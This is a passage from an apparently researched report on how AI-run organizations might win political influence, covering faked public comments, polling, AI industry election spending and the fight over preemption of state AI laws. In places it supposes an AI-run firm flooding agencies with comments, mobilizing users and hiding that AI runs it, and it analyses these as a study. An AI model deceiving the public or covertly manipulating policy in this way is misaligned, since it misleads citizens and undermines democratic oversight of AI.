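Companies and activists were faking support before chatbots made it easy. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had generated about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student on the other side had submitted 7.7 million under invented names. The commission repealed the rule and said it had considered the substance of comments and not their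 number, an approach that also disregards how many real people wrote.

A more recent campaign may have worked. In June 2025 the board of the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted 7 to 5 against proposed limits on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Most items before the board attract fewer than ten. Canary Media, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reported that a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy software company, to deliver the emails. The Times concluded that the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote.

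The agency later contacted about 175 of the apparent senders to ask whether they had written the comments. Five replied, and three of them said they had not, Planning Magazine reports. Five replies were too few to show how many of the comments were fake, or whether AI had written them. The agency is now considering a system that checks whether a commenter is human.

An AI-run organization could send comments like these to hundreds of agencies at almost no cost. As this becomes more common, officials are likely to give less weight to emails and more to things that are harder to fake, such as attending a hearing in person. That would favor firms with real local workers and customers.

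### Public opinion and election spending

Real supporters of an AI-run organization would face a suspicious public. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). In the same poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. That question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity bills.

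Other surveys are less negative. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026) cites Data for Progress polling in which about half of respondents, and 61 percent of those under 45, viewed AI favorably. These polls asked about AI in general, and people may judge a particular company by its prices and service. But opponents of an AI-run company could start with a much more receptive audience than Uber's opponents had in 2015.

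AI investors tried to gain influence with money, copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political committee. Two networks of committees fought over how strictly to regulate AI:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light national rules | Stricter regulation |
| Main backers | Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety rules |
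| Spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit published these results while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The network's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Its clearest victory came in a June primary, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. But candidates who had written major AI laws in Colorado and California won seats in the House.

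Both networks largely avoided close general elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In one exception, committees linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Bores calling an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign", though he had an obvious reason to say so.

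Bradley Tusk, an investor who ran Uber's 2015 campaign in New York, argues in Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned* that campaign donations and attack ads will not be nearly enough to stop new AI regulation. He advises AI companies to propose standards that their own products meet and, ideally, that competitors' products don't, much as Tesla benefited from narrow exemptions. This approach depends more on friendly legislators than on enthusiastic users.

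### Preemption of state AI laws

The AI industry has also sought federal preemption of state AI laws, much as Uber used state legislatures to override cities, but Congress has not yet passed a statute. The Senate rejected a broad version 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would preempt some state AI laws.

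Pressure may have weakened Colorado's AI law without a statute requiring the change. The state replaced its 2024 law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by a Republican and a Democrat. It would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. That version has better prospects once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though Trump could still veto it. The dispute was unresolved in early December. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States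 Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Republican legislator from Utah objected at a panel to a three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

In March 2026, the White House proposed a framework that would prevent states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under such a law, a state might struggle to close a legal shop because an AI system ran it, even if the shop had no political supporters. The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would leave states free to regulate businesses that use AI.

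### Which AI-run organizations could gain defenders?

The AI-run organization most likely to gain political defenders is a business that provides regular income to thousands of people in one area, such as a ride-hailing company in which AI has replaced the managers but not the drivers. An inexpensive medical or legal service could also gain defenders among people who can't get help elsewhere. An AI companion might have a few thousand very committed users, but they would be scattered across many countries and might side with regulators against the company. A trading firm with no customers and hardly any employees would have almost nobody to defend it, however much money it made.

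Users could support the organization without knowing that AI ran it. A driver, for example, can value the pay without knowing who sets it. Participants in the persuasion experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. GPT-4o's fans became attached to it even though they knew it was an AI model.

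Hiding that an AI runs the company would still be risky. Some states require disclosure in certain fields, and journalists or competitors would probably investigate a company once it was in a political fight. If a firm that had hidden its AI management mobilized its users, it could make legislators more suspicious, as TikTok did, and some of its supporters might feel deceived. A firm that disclosed its AI management from the start might attract fewer customers, but its opponents would have no secret to reveal.
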